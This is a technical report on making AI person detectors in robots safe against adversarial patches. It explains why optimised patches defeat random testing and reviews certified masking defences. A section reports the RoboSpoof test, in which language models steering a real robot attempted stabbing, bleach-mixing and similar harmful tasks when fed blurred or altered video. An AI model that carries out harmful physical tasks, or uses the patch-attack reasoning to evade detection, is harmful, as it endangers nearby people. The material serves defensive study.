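As a general safeguard, TR 5469 recommends a supervision function that takes over when it detects a safety problem. Many safety engineers go further and argue that AI should have no part in the protective stop. Michael Bearman, safety chief at the warehouse-robot company Vecna Robotics, writes in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* that AI can guide how a robot moves, but the systems that prevent collisions "must be independent and fail-safe".

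This is a strong answer to the research on patches. A safety laser scanner measures how long light takes to return and stops the robot when anything large enough enters the protected zone. It does not have to recognise a person, so an attacker has no label to change or confidence score to lower. A patch that fools the robot's camera can still spoil the task. But if the scanner covers the whole area, even an arm sent straight towards a worker cannot hit them unless the protective stop also fails. In the example above, the stop fails once in 228 years of running, however skilled the attacker is.

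Limits on speed and force, like those on the card picker's arm, add a second layer of protection that works even when the robot touches someone. ISO 10218-1 now has a separate class for robots that, as IBF Solutions explains, are too weak to pose a significant hazard. The standard includes a test of the maximum force these robots can exert.

Commercial products are moving in this direction too. The Sonair sensor uses sound. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes a PL c camera from the sensor maker SICK that measures distance by timing how long light takes to travel. Sensory Robotics (2026) uses the same principle in a certified system that slows and then stops a robot as a person approaches. The MR-1 robot in Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* has built-in distance sensing,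 and its manufacturer reports that all 47 of its safety functions meet PL d.

The argument is convincing for a warehouse truck or a welding robot, where nobody needs to be within reach while the machine moves at full speed. It is weaker where the robot has to work close to people. A scanner that stops the robot for any nearby object would also stop it from taking a card from someone's hand. The designer then has to rely on force limits, which do not help much if the robot holds a blade. Many laser scanners also monitor only a flat plane, so a person can lean over it and put an arm within reach of the robot.

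The need for productivity creates pressure to let AI help decide when a robot stops. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional safeguards often restrict autonomous machines too much. A robot that halts for every passing pallet wastes time, and an AI camera could let it continue when the object is not a person. The camera would then be part of the safety function, because a patch that made it classify a person as a pallet would keep the robot moving.

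ISO 10218-1, the industrial robot standard, does not cover consumer robots or service robots in public places, where strangers can put up patches. It also excludes hazards from handling dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. A patch that made a robot drop such a load could injure someone even if the arm never touched them.

### AI cameras with a safety rating

By 2026, at least one AI camera had a safety rating for stopping a machine. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces that its NeuraSafe sensor has been assessed to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. When the sensor detects a person in a dangerous area, it can stop the machine, prevent it from starting or warn the operator. Invanta describes it as the world's first certified camera sensor of its kind. The company sells its cheaper AI camera, NeuraSmart, only as an addition to other safety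 equipment.

SIL 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508, allows up to 10 dangerous failures per million hours, or one in about 11 years of continuous running. SIL 1 falls short of the PL d required for person detection on driverless trucks, so NeuraSafe could not perform that function alone at its present rating. Invanta's founder says the company is working on higher levels.

| Product | Method of detection | Announced safety rating | Effect |
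|---|---|---|---|
| Invanta NeuraSafe | AI on camera images | SIL 1 | Stops the machine or warns the operator |
| LUIS SAFE EDGE AI | AI on camera images | None given | Warns the driver |
| SICK safeVisionary2 | Travel time of light | PL c | Monitors a 3D protective field |
| Sonair ADAR | Ultrasound | SIL 2 and PL d | Puts the machine into a safe state |

A product can be called "safe" without being rated for a protective stop. The camera described in LUIS's *The world's first safe AI camera* detects people near commercial vehicles and warns the driver. LUIS mentions secured hardware and reliable communication with the vehicle, but gives no SIL or PL for the detection of people, and braking is a future aim. SICK sells its AI person detection separately from its PL c camera. Vollmuth's *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution* describes the person detection as software for a stereo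 camera that gives collision protection outdoors.

A certificate under IEC 61508 covers how often the hardware fails dangerously and how carefully the company developed the product. Neither SIL 1 nor SIL 2 measures the share of people an AI model detects or includes a standard test with adversarial patches. Invanta reports experience with harsh light and bad weather, but no trials with patterns designed to hide a person. A buyer who wants to know whether a printed jacket could hide a worker from the sensor would need separate evidence.

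Other developers are more cautious about how close AI is to this role. The research institute Fraunhofer IKS writes that technical and legal obstacles still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. This is hard to reconcile with Invanta's certificate unless the institute means more demanding uses. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes the institute's own camera system for people working beside robots, which is a prototype. The institute develops person detection for factories by following the safety process in ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO wrote for cars.

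## Why passing a random-noise test says little about the worst case

A buyer who asks a manufacturer to test an AI camera on thousands of random printed patterns will learn how often random noise hides a person from it, but not whether an attacker's pattern could. The test is inexpensive and its result is easy to interpret, but an attacker's pattern can have a far larger effect than any random one. This is mainly because a patch contains thousands of colour values, and their small effects on the detector's score largely cancel in a random pattern but add up in an optimised one.

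### Adding up 7,500 small effects

Suppose a detector's score for "person" is a weighted sum of colour values. For a patch of 50 by 50 pixels with three colour values each, the score is

$$s(p)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{7500} w_i\,p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is a colour value between 0 and 1, $w_i$ is its weight, and $b$ is the contribution from the rest of the image. In this example, every weight has the same size $c$, some positive and some negative, and the patch starts as mid-grey, with every value at 0.5.

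An attacker who wants to hide the person sets each value to 0 if its weight is positive and to 1 if the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by $0.5c$, for a total of $3{,}750c$.

In a random pattern, each value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Some of the changes raise the score and others lower it. One such value has a variance of 1/12, and the variances of independent values add up, so the standard deviation of the total is

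$$c\sqrt{7500/12}=25c$$

Only about one random pattern in 740 lowers the score by more than $75c$. The optimised pattern lowers it by 150 standard deviations.

The attacker rarely needs the full effect. If the detector misses the person once the score has fallen by $250c$, the attacker only needs to shift each value by one thirtieth in the right direction, which would look like a faint texture on the grey. The chance that a random pattern lowers the score that far is less than 1 in $10^{23}$. A tester trying a billion random patterns per second would need more than 4 million years on average to find one that does.

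Random testing can miss the patterns that work even if there are extremely many of them. If $10^{17{,}000}$ of the more than $10^{18{,}000}$ possible patterns hid the person, the chance of drawing one at random would be less than 1 in $10^{1{,}000}$.

For a patch with $n$ colour values, the largest possible effect is $\sqrt{3n}$ times the standard deviation of the effect of random patches. For a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, this ratio is 300. Random tests therefore become less informative about the worst case as the patch grows.

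### Where real networks differ

The weights in a real network are unequal, which narrows the gap. If only 75 of the 7,500 values affected the score, the ratio would be 15 instead of 150, and with a single value it would be 1.7, which a random test would easily cover. Distance also lowers the ratio. When the camera is so far away that it resolves only blocks of 5 by 5 pixels, the patch has 300 independent values and the ratio is 30.

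Real scores are also not linear. The effect of one pixel depends on the others, so an attacker has to adjust the pattern over many rounds and may never find the best one. A random patch can do some damage by covering part of the scene or looking unfamiliar. In the robot-control tests, random sheets lowered the success rate by about 16 percentage points and optimised ones by about 60.

Optimised changes also do much more damage than random ones in real networks. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) tested LeWorldModel, a world model that plans its movements towards a picture of the desired result. The attack changed each colour value in that picture by at most 8 of 255 levels, too little for a person to notice. The success rate fell from 86% to 30% in a navigation task and from 61.2% to 26% in an arm-positioning task, while uniform random noise was harmless. The attack altered the whole picture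 rather than adding a patch, and it did less damage in tasks that depended less on the position it falsified.

### The square root of the number of dimensions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a theorem relating random noise to the worst-case change, which is the smallest change across all directions that makes a classifier change its label. When an image has a large number of values, $d$, a random direction is almost at right angles to the most damaging one, and typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each step leads towards the classifier's decision boundary. Random noise therefore has to be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the worst-case change to have the same effect.

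Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can search only some directions. Chance selects $m$ of the $d$ dimensions, and the attacker finds the smallest successful change $r_m$ within them:

$$\|r_m\|\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\ \|r^*\|$$

Setting $m=1$ gives random noise, for which the theorem's constants are loose and $\sqrt{d}$ is only a rough guide, while $m=d$ gives the full worst case. An attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as large as $r^*$, which Fawzi and colleagues note may still be imperceptible in complex visual tasks. Most of the protection that randomness gives therefore disappears once an attacker can choose even a small part of the input.

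A 50 by 50 pixel patch covers about 1.4% of a 416 by 416 image. If the patch were as influential as a random 1.4% of the image's dimensions, an attacker would need a change about 8 times as large as one spread over the whole image. Random noise over the whole image would have to be about 720 times as large as the attacker's whole-image change. These figures are only estimates because patch pixels are neighbours rather than a random selection, and an attacker can do better by putting the patch in an influential place.

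The theorem is exact for linear classifiers. For other classifiers, it requires the decision boundary to be nearly flat close to the image. Fawzi and colleagues measure the boundary's curvature by fitting the largest ball they can against it from either side. The curvature the theorem allows shrinks in proportion to $m/d$. They report that their estimates were very accurate for the deep networks they tested. A strongly curved boundary could make random noise either more or less harmful than the rule predicts.

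### What 3,000 trials without a miss establish

A random test does support a precise statement about chance. If a camera misses a person with probability $p$ in each independent trial, it passes $N$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% for 3,000 trials gives

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.001$$

If a camera has no misses in $N$ trials, a tester can state with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most about $3/N$. For 3,000 trials, that is 0.1%. To show that the camera misses no more than one approach in 20 million, which would match the hardware in the earlier example, the tester would need about 60 million trials without a miss.

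Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, developed this kind of test into a certificate for neural networks. Their certificate limits the probability of misclassification to $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, if the network classifies all $N$ random samples correctly and

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+1\right)$$

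For a limit of 0.1% and 95% confidence, this formula requires about 8,000 samples. The direct calculation above requires only 3,000 because the formula is a sufficient condition from a more general theory. For 99.999% confidence, the level used in their experiments, the formula requires about 25,000.

The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network, and the noise can follow any distribution the tester can sample from. This is a considerable advantage over worst-case proofs. On networks that read handwritten digits, Anderson and Sojoudi certified noise ranges about 7 to 44 times as wide as those from an earlier method, PROVEN, at the same probability level. PROVEN also bounds the effect of random noise, but its results are conservative because it starts from worst-case bounds.

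Both calculations require independent trials from the conditions the robot will meet. Three thousand consecutive images from a camera running at 30 per second are 100 seconds of video, often of the same person in the same light, so they count for far fewer than 3,000 trials. A test in a bright hall gives no bound for a dark one.

Neither calculation bounds the failure rate when someone chooses the input. If one possible sticker in a million makes a detector fail, the detector will almost certainly pass 3,000 random trials, but it will fail every time an attacker uses that sticker.

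### The case for testing with noise

Others share Zhao's view that worst-case tests are often unnecessary. In *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (2020), Anderson and Sojoudi argue that random uncertainty "often models reality more accurately than worst-case uncertainty". Rejecting every detector that could conceivably fail may also leave a developer with none to use.

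Their argument assumes that the developer knows the distribution of the disturbances or can model it well. That is realistic for sensor noise, which the developer can measure. An attacker's choice has no comparable distribution, and the attacker can change it as soon as they learn what the test covered. Two years later, the same two researchers and Gautam took the stricter position that real-world systems should be reliable at all times, including in worst-case situations (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*).

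Noise tests also carry some information about attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. If the classifier then makes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, its nearest error lies at a distance of

$$D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

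where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. In a small colour image with 3,072 values, a typical noisy version lies 5.54 from the original. An error rate of 1% at that distance therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer.

Ford and colleagues found that most test images followed this relationship closely in ordinary networks and in networks trained on noisy images. A network trained on attacks deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. Individual images can fit the formula less closely. Noise caused one photograph of a panda to be labeled "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, and at that rate the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. A search found one at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur,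 at only 0.024.

For any model, linear or not, if the error rate under noise is $\mu$, at least half of the noisy images lie within the distance $D$ of an error. A model that fails often in noise therefore has errors close to most noisy images, and an attacker can look for them. A model that rarely fails in noise can still have errors close to the original image, because they can lie in a tiny region that random noise almost never hits.

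Even in the linear case, a good noise result implies only a small distance. Lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a million, a 10,000-fold improvement, only about doubles $D$, from 0.23 to 0.48. A test with 3,000 noisy versions of one image and no errors would support a distance of about 0.31, still about 18 times smaller than the noise. These distances describe slight changes across the whole image and do not directly measure resistance to a patch, which can completely replace the pixels it covers.

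Ford and colleagues recommend noise tests for another purpose, checking defences against attack. Some defences only hide the gradient that an attack program follows, so the attack stalls while the errors remain. Noise tests don't use the gradient, and Ford and colleagues found that error rates under noise could distinguish these defences from ones that had moved the errors farther from the original inputs.

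### Between the average and the worst case

Several measures fall between a purely random test and a full worst-case analysis. They differ in what is random and what an opponent, or a pessimistic tester, can choose.

| Measure | Left to chance | Chosen to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average under noise | The disturbance | Nothing |
| Probabilistic robustness | The disturbance | Nothing, but the tester sets how many failures to tolerate |
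| Distributional robustness | The disturbance | The mix of conditions, within limits |
| Semi-random robustness | Which directions can change | The change within those directions |
| Worst case | Nothing | The whole disturbance, within the threat model |

Probabilistic robustness replaces the average with a guarantee for nearly all disturbances. Anderson and Sojoudi define a safety level $s$, which is positive or zero when the output is safe. For a person detector, it could be the confidence score minus the threshold. The probabilistic robustness level is then

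$$\bar r(\epsilon)=\sup\{r:\Pr[s\ge r]\ge 1-\epsilon\}$$

or the highest safety level that the network reaches in at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of cases. In scene C of the earlier sticker example, one sticker in 100 caused an error. With $\epsilon$ at 2%, scene C passes. With $\epsilon$ at zero, it fails, because every sticker that chance could select must then be safe. The choice of $\epsilon$ therefore decides whether the rare sticker counts, and an attacker's sticker is likely to be a rare one.

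Distributional robustness addresses a different weakness of random tests, the assumption that conditions in use will match those in the test. The tester defines a set $\mathcal{U}$ of plausible distributions and looks for the worst of them. As a miss rate, this is

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \Pr_{x'\sim Q}[f(x')\ne y]$$

Suppose a camera misses 0.1% of people through a clean lens and 20% through a dirty one. If the lens was dirty in 1% of the trials, the average miss rate is about 0.3%. If the lens might be dirty up to 10% of the time in a real warehouse, the worst plausible miss rate is about 2.1%. Anderson and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the tester considers every distribution within a set distance of the observed data. A wider limit gives a more cautious result, and some researchers regard worst-case robustness as a special case of this approach.

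Testers can also choose difficult conditions by hand. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, 2025) reports more than 500 trials on real robots in twelve unusual conditions, run to check RoboART, a method that predicts how much a robot's performance will drop. RoboART's predicted success rates differed from the real ones by less than 0.19 on average. That error is acceptable for deciding which conditions to try first, but too large to establish that a robot is safe. Baseline performance improved by a factor of two to seven with new training data collected in the conditions RoboART predicted would be hardest.

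### Blurred and altered video on a real robot

Ordinary image degradation can do almost as much harm as deliberate deception. The clearest evidence is RoboSpoof, a November 2026 test linked to Robocurve, a company that, according to its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, builds independent robot benchmarks. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* ("One blurry spot on the camera, and a robot with AI grabs a knife").

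Five general-purpose models took turns controlling a real two-armed robot: GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. Each model received images from three cameras, chose a movement and then received new images. The researchers gave each model five harmful tasks, and the correct response to all of them was to refuse. The tasks were to stab an object that turned out to be a baby doll, lower a live power socket into water, pour water into a toaster, mix bleach with ammonia, and make someone a drink from a bleach bottle. In reality, the bottles were empty and the socket had no power.

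The researchers ran every task with clear images, with all images blurred, and with images altered to make the scene look harmless. In the altered video, apples replaced the doll and the socket, a saucepan replaced the toaster, and the bottles carried the names of ordinary drinks. The researchers changed only the video feed, without moving the real objects or printing a patch.

| Images sent to the model | Harmful tasks attempted | Share |
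|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| Altered | 291 of 300 | 97% |

The models sometimes attempted the tasks even with clear images. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), which used a similar robot and set of tasks, reports that a model's refusals in chat do not carry over when it controls a robot. When blur hid much of the visible evidence of danger, the models usually continued instead of treating the poor view as a reason to stop. They attempted the stabbing task in 85% of the blurred trials.

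The overall difference between blur and altered video is small partly because most of the models attempted nearly every harmful task even with blur. If all five models had equal numbers of trials, four of them attempted 236 of 240 tasks with blur and all 240 with altered video. Gemini, the most cautious model, attempted 45% with blurred images and 85% with altered ones, so deliberate deception was nearly twice as effective against it. People chose the replacement images rather than optimising patterns against each model, so the overall attempt rate of 97% with altered video is not a measured worst case.

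Blur is much easier to cause than a convincing false video. An attacker must have access to the feed to replace a bottle label in it, but can blur the image without that access by smearing the lens with a greasy thumb. Dirt can have a similar effect without an attacker. A few trials with blurred images would have exposed this weakness. The researchers recommend a mechanism that stops the robot when it lacks information, even if the user tells it to continue.

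As Antipov points out, the percentages measure attempts rather than injuries. A separate AI model judged the behaviour, and the researchers did not check where the objects ended up. The test also used only harmful instructions, so 88% is not the share of a working robot's tasks that would go wrong with a dirty lens.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) also caution, in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, that their simulation results do not reflect real-world failure rates. The simulations involved no attacker, but the researchers designed the scenarios to reveal failures. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, often a sign in these tests that a model had failed to understand its surroundings. To estimate real-world rates, a tester would also need to know how often a robot meets such a situation.

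## Defences that prove a patch cannot change the output

Random tests can miss a rare patch pattern that changes the output, and there are too many possible patterns to try them all. A defence can avoid that search by covering part of the image with a black square. If the square hides the whole patch, the model receives the same pixels whatever the attacker printed. Only the patch's position then matters, and a set of a few dozen squares can include one that hides the patch wherever it is.

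The patch could be anywhere in the image, or absent, so the software has to try every square and choose which result to use. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) solved this problem for image classifiers, which give the whole image a single label. The method works with any classifier, and CertVLA, the masking defence for robot control models, uses a similar idea.

### How PatchCleanser chooses its masks

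The developer first sets the largest patch to defend against, then spaces the square masks so that at least one of them completely covers any patch up to that size. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask needs a width of at least

$$m=p+s-1$$

For an image 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide (about 2% of the area), six masks across must each be 64 pixels wide and spaced 33 pixels apart. The mask at the left edge covers every patch that starts between pixels 0 and 32, and the next mask covers those that start between pixels 33 and 65. Six positions across and six down make 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

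### Two rounds of masking

In the first round, the software applies each mask in turn and classifies the 36 masked images. If all the labels agree, as they usually do when there is no patch, it outputs that label.

If the labels disagree, the software starts a second round. For each mask that produced a minority label, it keeps that mask in place, adds every mask in the set in turn and classifies each resulting image. If every image gets the same minority label, the software outputs that label. If no minority label passes this check, it outputs the majority label.

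Suppose a photograph shows a person, and a patch makes the classifier label it "pallet". With 33 of the masks, enough of the patch stays visible that the classifier still outputs "pallet". Two masks each cover half the patch, which changes the label to "bicycle". One mask covers the whole patch, which changes the label to "person". The software checks "bicycle" and rejects it, because one of the added masks covers the patch and changes the label to "person". When the software checks "person", the patch is already covered, every added mask leaves the label unchanged, and the software outputs "person".

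This works only if the classifier can still recognise the person with two masks in the way. To check, a tester takes a labelled photograph without a patch and tries every pair of masks:

$$f(x\odot m_i\odot m_j)=y\quad\text{for all } i\le j$$

Here $x\odot m_i\odot m_j$ is the photograph $x$ with the pixels under masks $m_i$ and $m_j$ blacked out, $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the correct label. If $f$ outputs $y$ for every pair of masks, no patch of the permitted size can make PatchCleanser mislabel that photograph.

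For the proof, suppose the photograph passes, an attacker adds a patch, and mask $M$ covers it. With $M$ in place, the image is identical to the masked original, so $M$ produces the right label in the first round and the masks cannot all produce the same wrong label. A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because $M$ is also one of the masks added in that round and produces the right label. If the right label is in the minority, it passes, because $M$ already hides the patch and the classifier still gives the right label under any second mask. If it is in the majority, the software outputs it after every wrong minority label has failed.

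A mask paired with itself is a single mask, so the tester needs 36 images with one mask and $36\times35/2=630$ images with two different masks, or 666 in total. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, classifying those 666 images covers more than $10^{7{,}000}$ possible patterns at each position. A running system needs only the 36 single-mask images if the classifier gives them all the same label, and up to 666 images if it does not.

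A certificate applies to a labelled test photograph. A deployed robot has neither the correct label nor a patch-free copy of the scene, so it cannot tell whether the guarantee holds for the image it is processing. Certified accuracy therefore estimates how often the guarantee will hold in similar scenes. *MRCert* (2026) aims to extend certification to the images a deployed system receives, which may already contain a patch.

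### When a mask hides the evidence

On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same model without a defence. Its certified accuracy against one patch covering 2% of the image was 62.1%, while the best earlier method reached 26.0%. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell to 20.5% against a patch covering a quarter of the image.

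Road signs are much harder to certify, because a small symbol in the middle often determines the class. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs with two ordinary classifiers and could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. With one of those classifiers, a single mask over the centre raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified, because a 30 looks like an 80 once the digits are covered.

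The researchers then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks, mostly near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. The proof remained valid because the masks and the voting rule did not change. With the defence, the better model's accuracy on clean signs was 93.7%, down from 96.1% before the new training. An ordinary model with no defence scored 99.2%, so the defended model misread about five more signs in every hundred when there was no attack.

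The same experiment shows that accuracy measured under attack can be much higher than certified accuracy. The better model labelled 85.7% of signs correctly with an optimised patch in view, but only 60.0% had a certificate. Saxena and colleagues optimised their patches against the undefended classifier, so an adaptive attack on the whole defence would probably lower the 85.7%, but it could not lower the 60.0%.

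### Why detection is harder

A detector returns a list of boxes instead of one label, so there is no single answer to vote on across the masked images. A mask over half a person may shrink the person's box, move it or remove it. A patch can also hide one object without affecting the others, so the proof has to treat each object separately.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) adds a more robust model alongside an ordinary detector. This model looks at small overlapping regions, each 33 pixels wide, and scores how likely each is to contain part of an object. Because the regions are small, a patch can affect only the scores near it. If the patch is 32 pixels wide and neighbouring regions start 8 pixels apart, it can change at most an 8 by 8 block of scores in a 48 by 48 grid. The software also replaces negative scores with zero, so the attacker can, at worst, reduce the scores in that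 block to zero. The proof succeeds if the remaining scores still reveal the object.

The software then compares the two models' outputs. It raises an alarm if the sturdier model finds a cluster of object-like regions where the detector has no box. If the detector has a box where the sturdier model finds nothing, the software keeps the box, so the sturdier model's frequent misses do little harm on ordinary images. If an object is certified, either the detector will find at least part of it or the software will raise an alarm.

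An alarm suits a robot that can stop safely, but an attacker can trigger it on purpose. In one comparison, DetectorGuard also raised false alarms on 5.2% of clean images, which would mean about three every two seconds at 30 images per second.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) returned to masking and removed the alarm. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and blacks out each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 masked images. If a patch lies on a person's left shoulder, one of the masks covers the patch and everything else on that side of a line beside it. An ordinary detector may still find the person from the other arm and leg. Because the masks cover large areas, the software does not need information about the patch's size or shape.

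The masked images produce many partial boxes for the same object. ObjectSeeker discards a partial box if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box with the same label from the unmasked image, and merges the leftovers. An attacker could exploit this rule by creating a false box that swallows a good partial box. The certificate allows for this by counting only the part of the object that such a false box would have to cover:

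$$\frac{0.6\,|b|-|b\setminus g|}{|g|}>T$$

Here $|b|$ is the area of the partial box, $|g|$ is the area of the object's true box, and $|b\setminus g|$ is the area of the partial box that lies outside the true one. $T$ is the share of the object that the output has to cover. If the true box has an area of 100 and the partial box has an area of 50, with 5 of that outside the true box, the left side is (30 − 5) / 100, or 25%. Some box with the right label will then cover more than a quarter of the object, whatever pattern the attacker chooses. To certify the object, the tester has to find, for each position the patch could take, a mask that hides the patch and leaves a good enough partial box.

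### A box that overlaps is weaker than a correct box

The main ObjectSeeker results set $T$ to zero, so they guarantee only that at least one box with the right label overlaps the object, however slightly. The box may be far too small or far too large, and even a box around the entire image would qualify. Xiang and colleagues point out that DetectorGuard could meet the same standard by outputting image-sized boxes of every class whenever it raises an alarm.

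This weak guarantee is enough for a robot that stops whenever a "person" box appears anywhere in view, but not for one that estimates distance from the size of the box, as many person-following drones do. A stricter version of ObjectSeeker guarantees an intersection over union above 0.5, the usual pass mark, but only for patches well away from the object. On VOC, a set of everyday photographs, it certified 48.3% of objects, compared with 58.9% for simple overlap. Neither version prevents a patch from making the detector report a person who isn't there.

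### Accuracy, patch size and computing time

The clean scores below are the share of correct labels for PatchCleanser and average precision for the two detectors. For the detectors, the certified figure is the share of all objects that the defence provably does not lose when set to find 80% of objects in clean images (60% for COCO). VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, and KITTI contains driving scenes.

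| Defence and test images | Patch size | Clean score without and with defence | Certified, patch anywhere | Certified, patch far from object | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ImageNet | 2% | 84.8%, 83.9% | 62.1% | n/a | 672 ms |
| PatchCleanser with fewer masks, ImageNet | 2% | 84.8%, 82.7% | 44.3% | n/a | 79 ms |
| PatchCleanser with mask training, road signs | 2.4% | 97.9%, 93.7% | 60.0% | n/a | not reported |
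| DetectorGuard, VOC | 1% | 94.3%, 93.0% | 12.0% | 32.7% | 54 ms on two graphics cards |
| ObjectSeeker, VOC | 1% | 94.3%, 92.9% | 18.0% | 58.9% | 40 ms on eight graphics cards |
| ObjectSeeker, COCO | 1% | 70.3%, 69.3% | 15.5% | 41.5% | not reported |
| ObjectSeeker, KITTI | 1% | 93.2%, 92.9% | 10.3% | 82.3% | not reported |

The times come from different hardware, and both detector times come from different settings than the accuracy figures beside them. Xiang and Mittal timed DetectorGuard with an older base detector, and ObjectSeeker needed smaller images and 10 lines in each direction instead of 30 to reach 40 milliseconds.

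The position of the patch affects the detector results more than anything else in the table. In the driving scenes, ObjectSeeker certified 82.3% of cars, pedestrians and cyclists against a patch elsewhere in the picture, but only 10.3% when the patch could lie on the object. A poster on a wall is therefore a much smaller threat than a printed jacket. Both figures are conservative because the proof allows for an attacker who can set every pixel of the patch exactly, which no printer can do.

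### Progress since 2022

The detector results are four to five years old, but ObjectSeeker still seems to be the strongest published detector with a certificate against patches. *DisPatch* (2025) used it as the certifiable method in a comparison of defences. *LipSSD* describes two other ways to prove a detector robust: formal verification, which has so far worked only for small models, and median smoothing, which covers slight changes spread over the whole image rather than a patch that replaces part of it.

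Most of the recent work concerns classifiers. *PatchCURE* (2023) saves computing time by masking features inside the network instead of reprocessing the whole image for every mask. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels. It can certify that a person is somewhere in the picture, which is a step towards detection, but it does not produce a bounding box.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces PatchCleanser's second round with a count. Its masks cover every possible patch exactly $k$ times, and when the labels disagree, the software outputs a label that occurs exactly $k$ times. The number of classifications therefore grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. The paper reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's. But the counting rule seems to have a gap. If the classifier still gives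 the right label on exactly one image where the patch is visible, that label occurs $k+1$ times, and the software falls back on the majority label, which may be wrong. The improvement is hard to rely on until this is resolved.

Other researchers certify only that an attack will raise an alarm. This weaker guarantee can be proved for more images. In the PatchCleanser tests, an alarm-only method called Minority Reports reached a certified accuracy of 74.3% at its best setting, and about 60% when its clean accuracy matched PatchCleanser's. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended such proofs to images that the classifier mislabels even without a patch, which earlier methods could not certify.

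### Larger patches, several patches and small people

Every certificate assumes a maximum patch size, and PatchCleanser also uses that size to build its masks. If the real patch is larger, every mask may fail to cover it, and the proof no longer applies. Overestimating the size is safer. As Xiang and colleagues raised the assumed area to four times the real area, PatchCleanser's clean accuracy hardly changed, though its certified accuracy fell gradually.

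Researchers state the limit on patch size as a share of the image, but a patch's share grows as a robot approaches it. For a camera with an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels and a focal length of 600 pixels, a patch the size of an A4 sheet fills less than 0.1% of the image from 6 metres away, 1% at about 1.6 metres and nearly 10% at half a metre. A certificate for a 1% patch therefore stops covering this one when the robot gets close, which is when a collision becomes likely.

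At longer range, the same limit is too strict. A standing person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide fills less than 1% of that image from 6 metres away, so a 1% patch could cover the whole person, and no defence could certify that they will be found. A hand 20 centimetres long and 10 wide fills about 0.8% even at 1 metre, so a nearby worker with only a hand in view can be as hard to certify as someone standing much farther away. Small objects also help explain the low scores on COCO, where 47.2% of the objects are smaller than a 1% patch. A tester could avoid both problems by setting the patch's size in centimetres and converting it to pixels for each distance.

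Several patches are harder to handle than one. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser checks 666 masked images to certify a photograph against one patch. To certify it against two, it would have to check every combination of up to four masks, or 66,711 images. On 500 ImageNet photographs, its certified accuracy was 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% against two covering 1% each. ObjectSeeker's certified share on VOC fell to an estimated 5.1% when two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, could lie anywhere. The figure is an estimate because the researchers checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions. *DisPatch* found that ObjectSeeker's performance dropped significantly on a set of images, most of which contained several patches.

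The proofs also assume that a patch changes only the pixels it covers. But many cameras set their exposure automatically, so a large bright sheet can darken the rest of the picture, including the person. Masking the sheet would not undo that change. Locking the exposure would remove this particular problem, but the camera would then work less well in changing light.

### The cost of a delay

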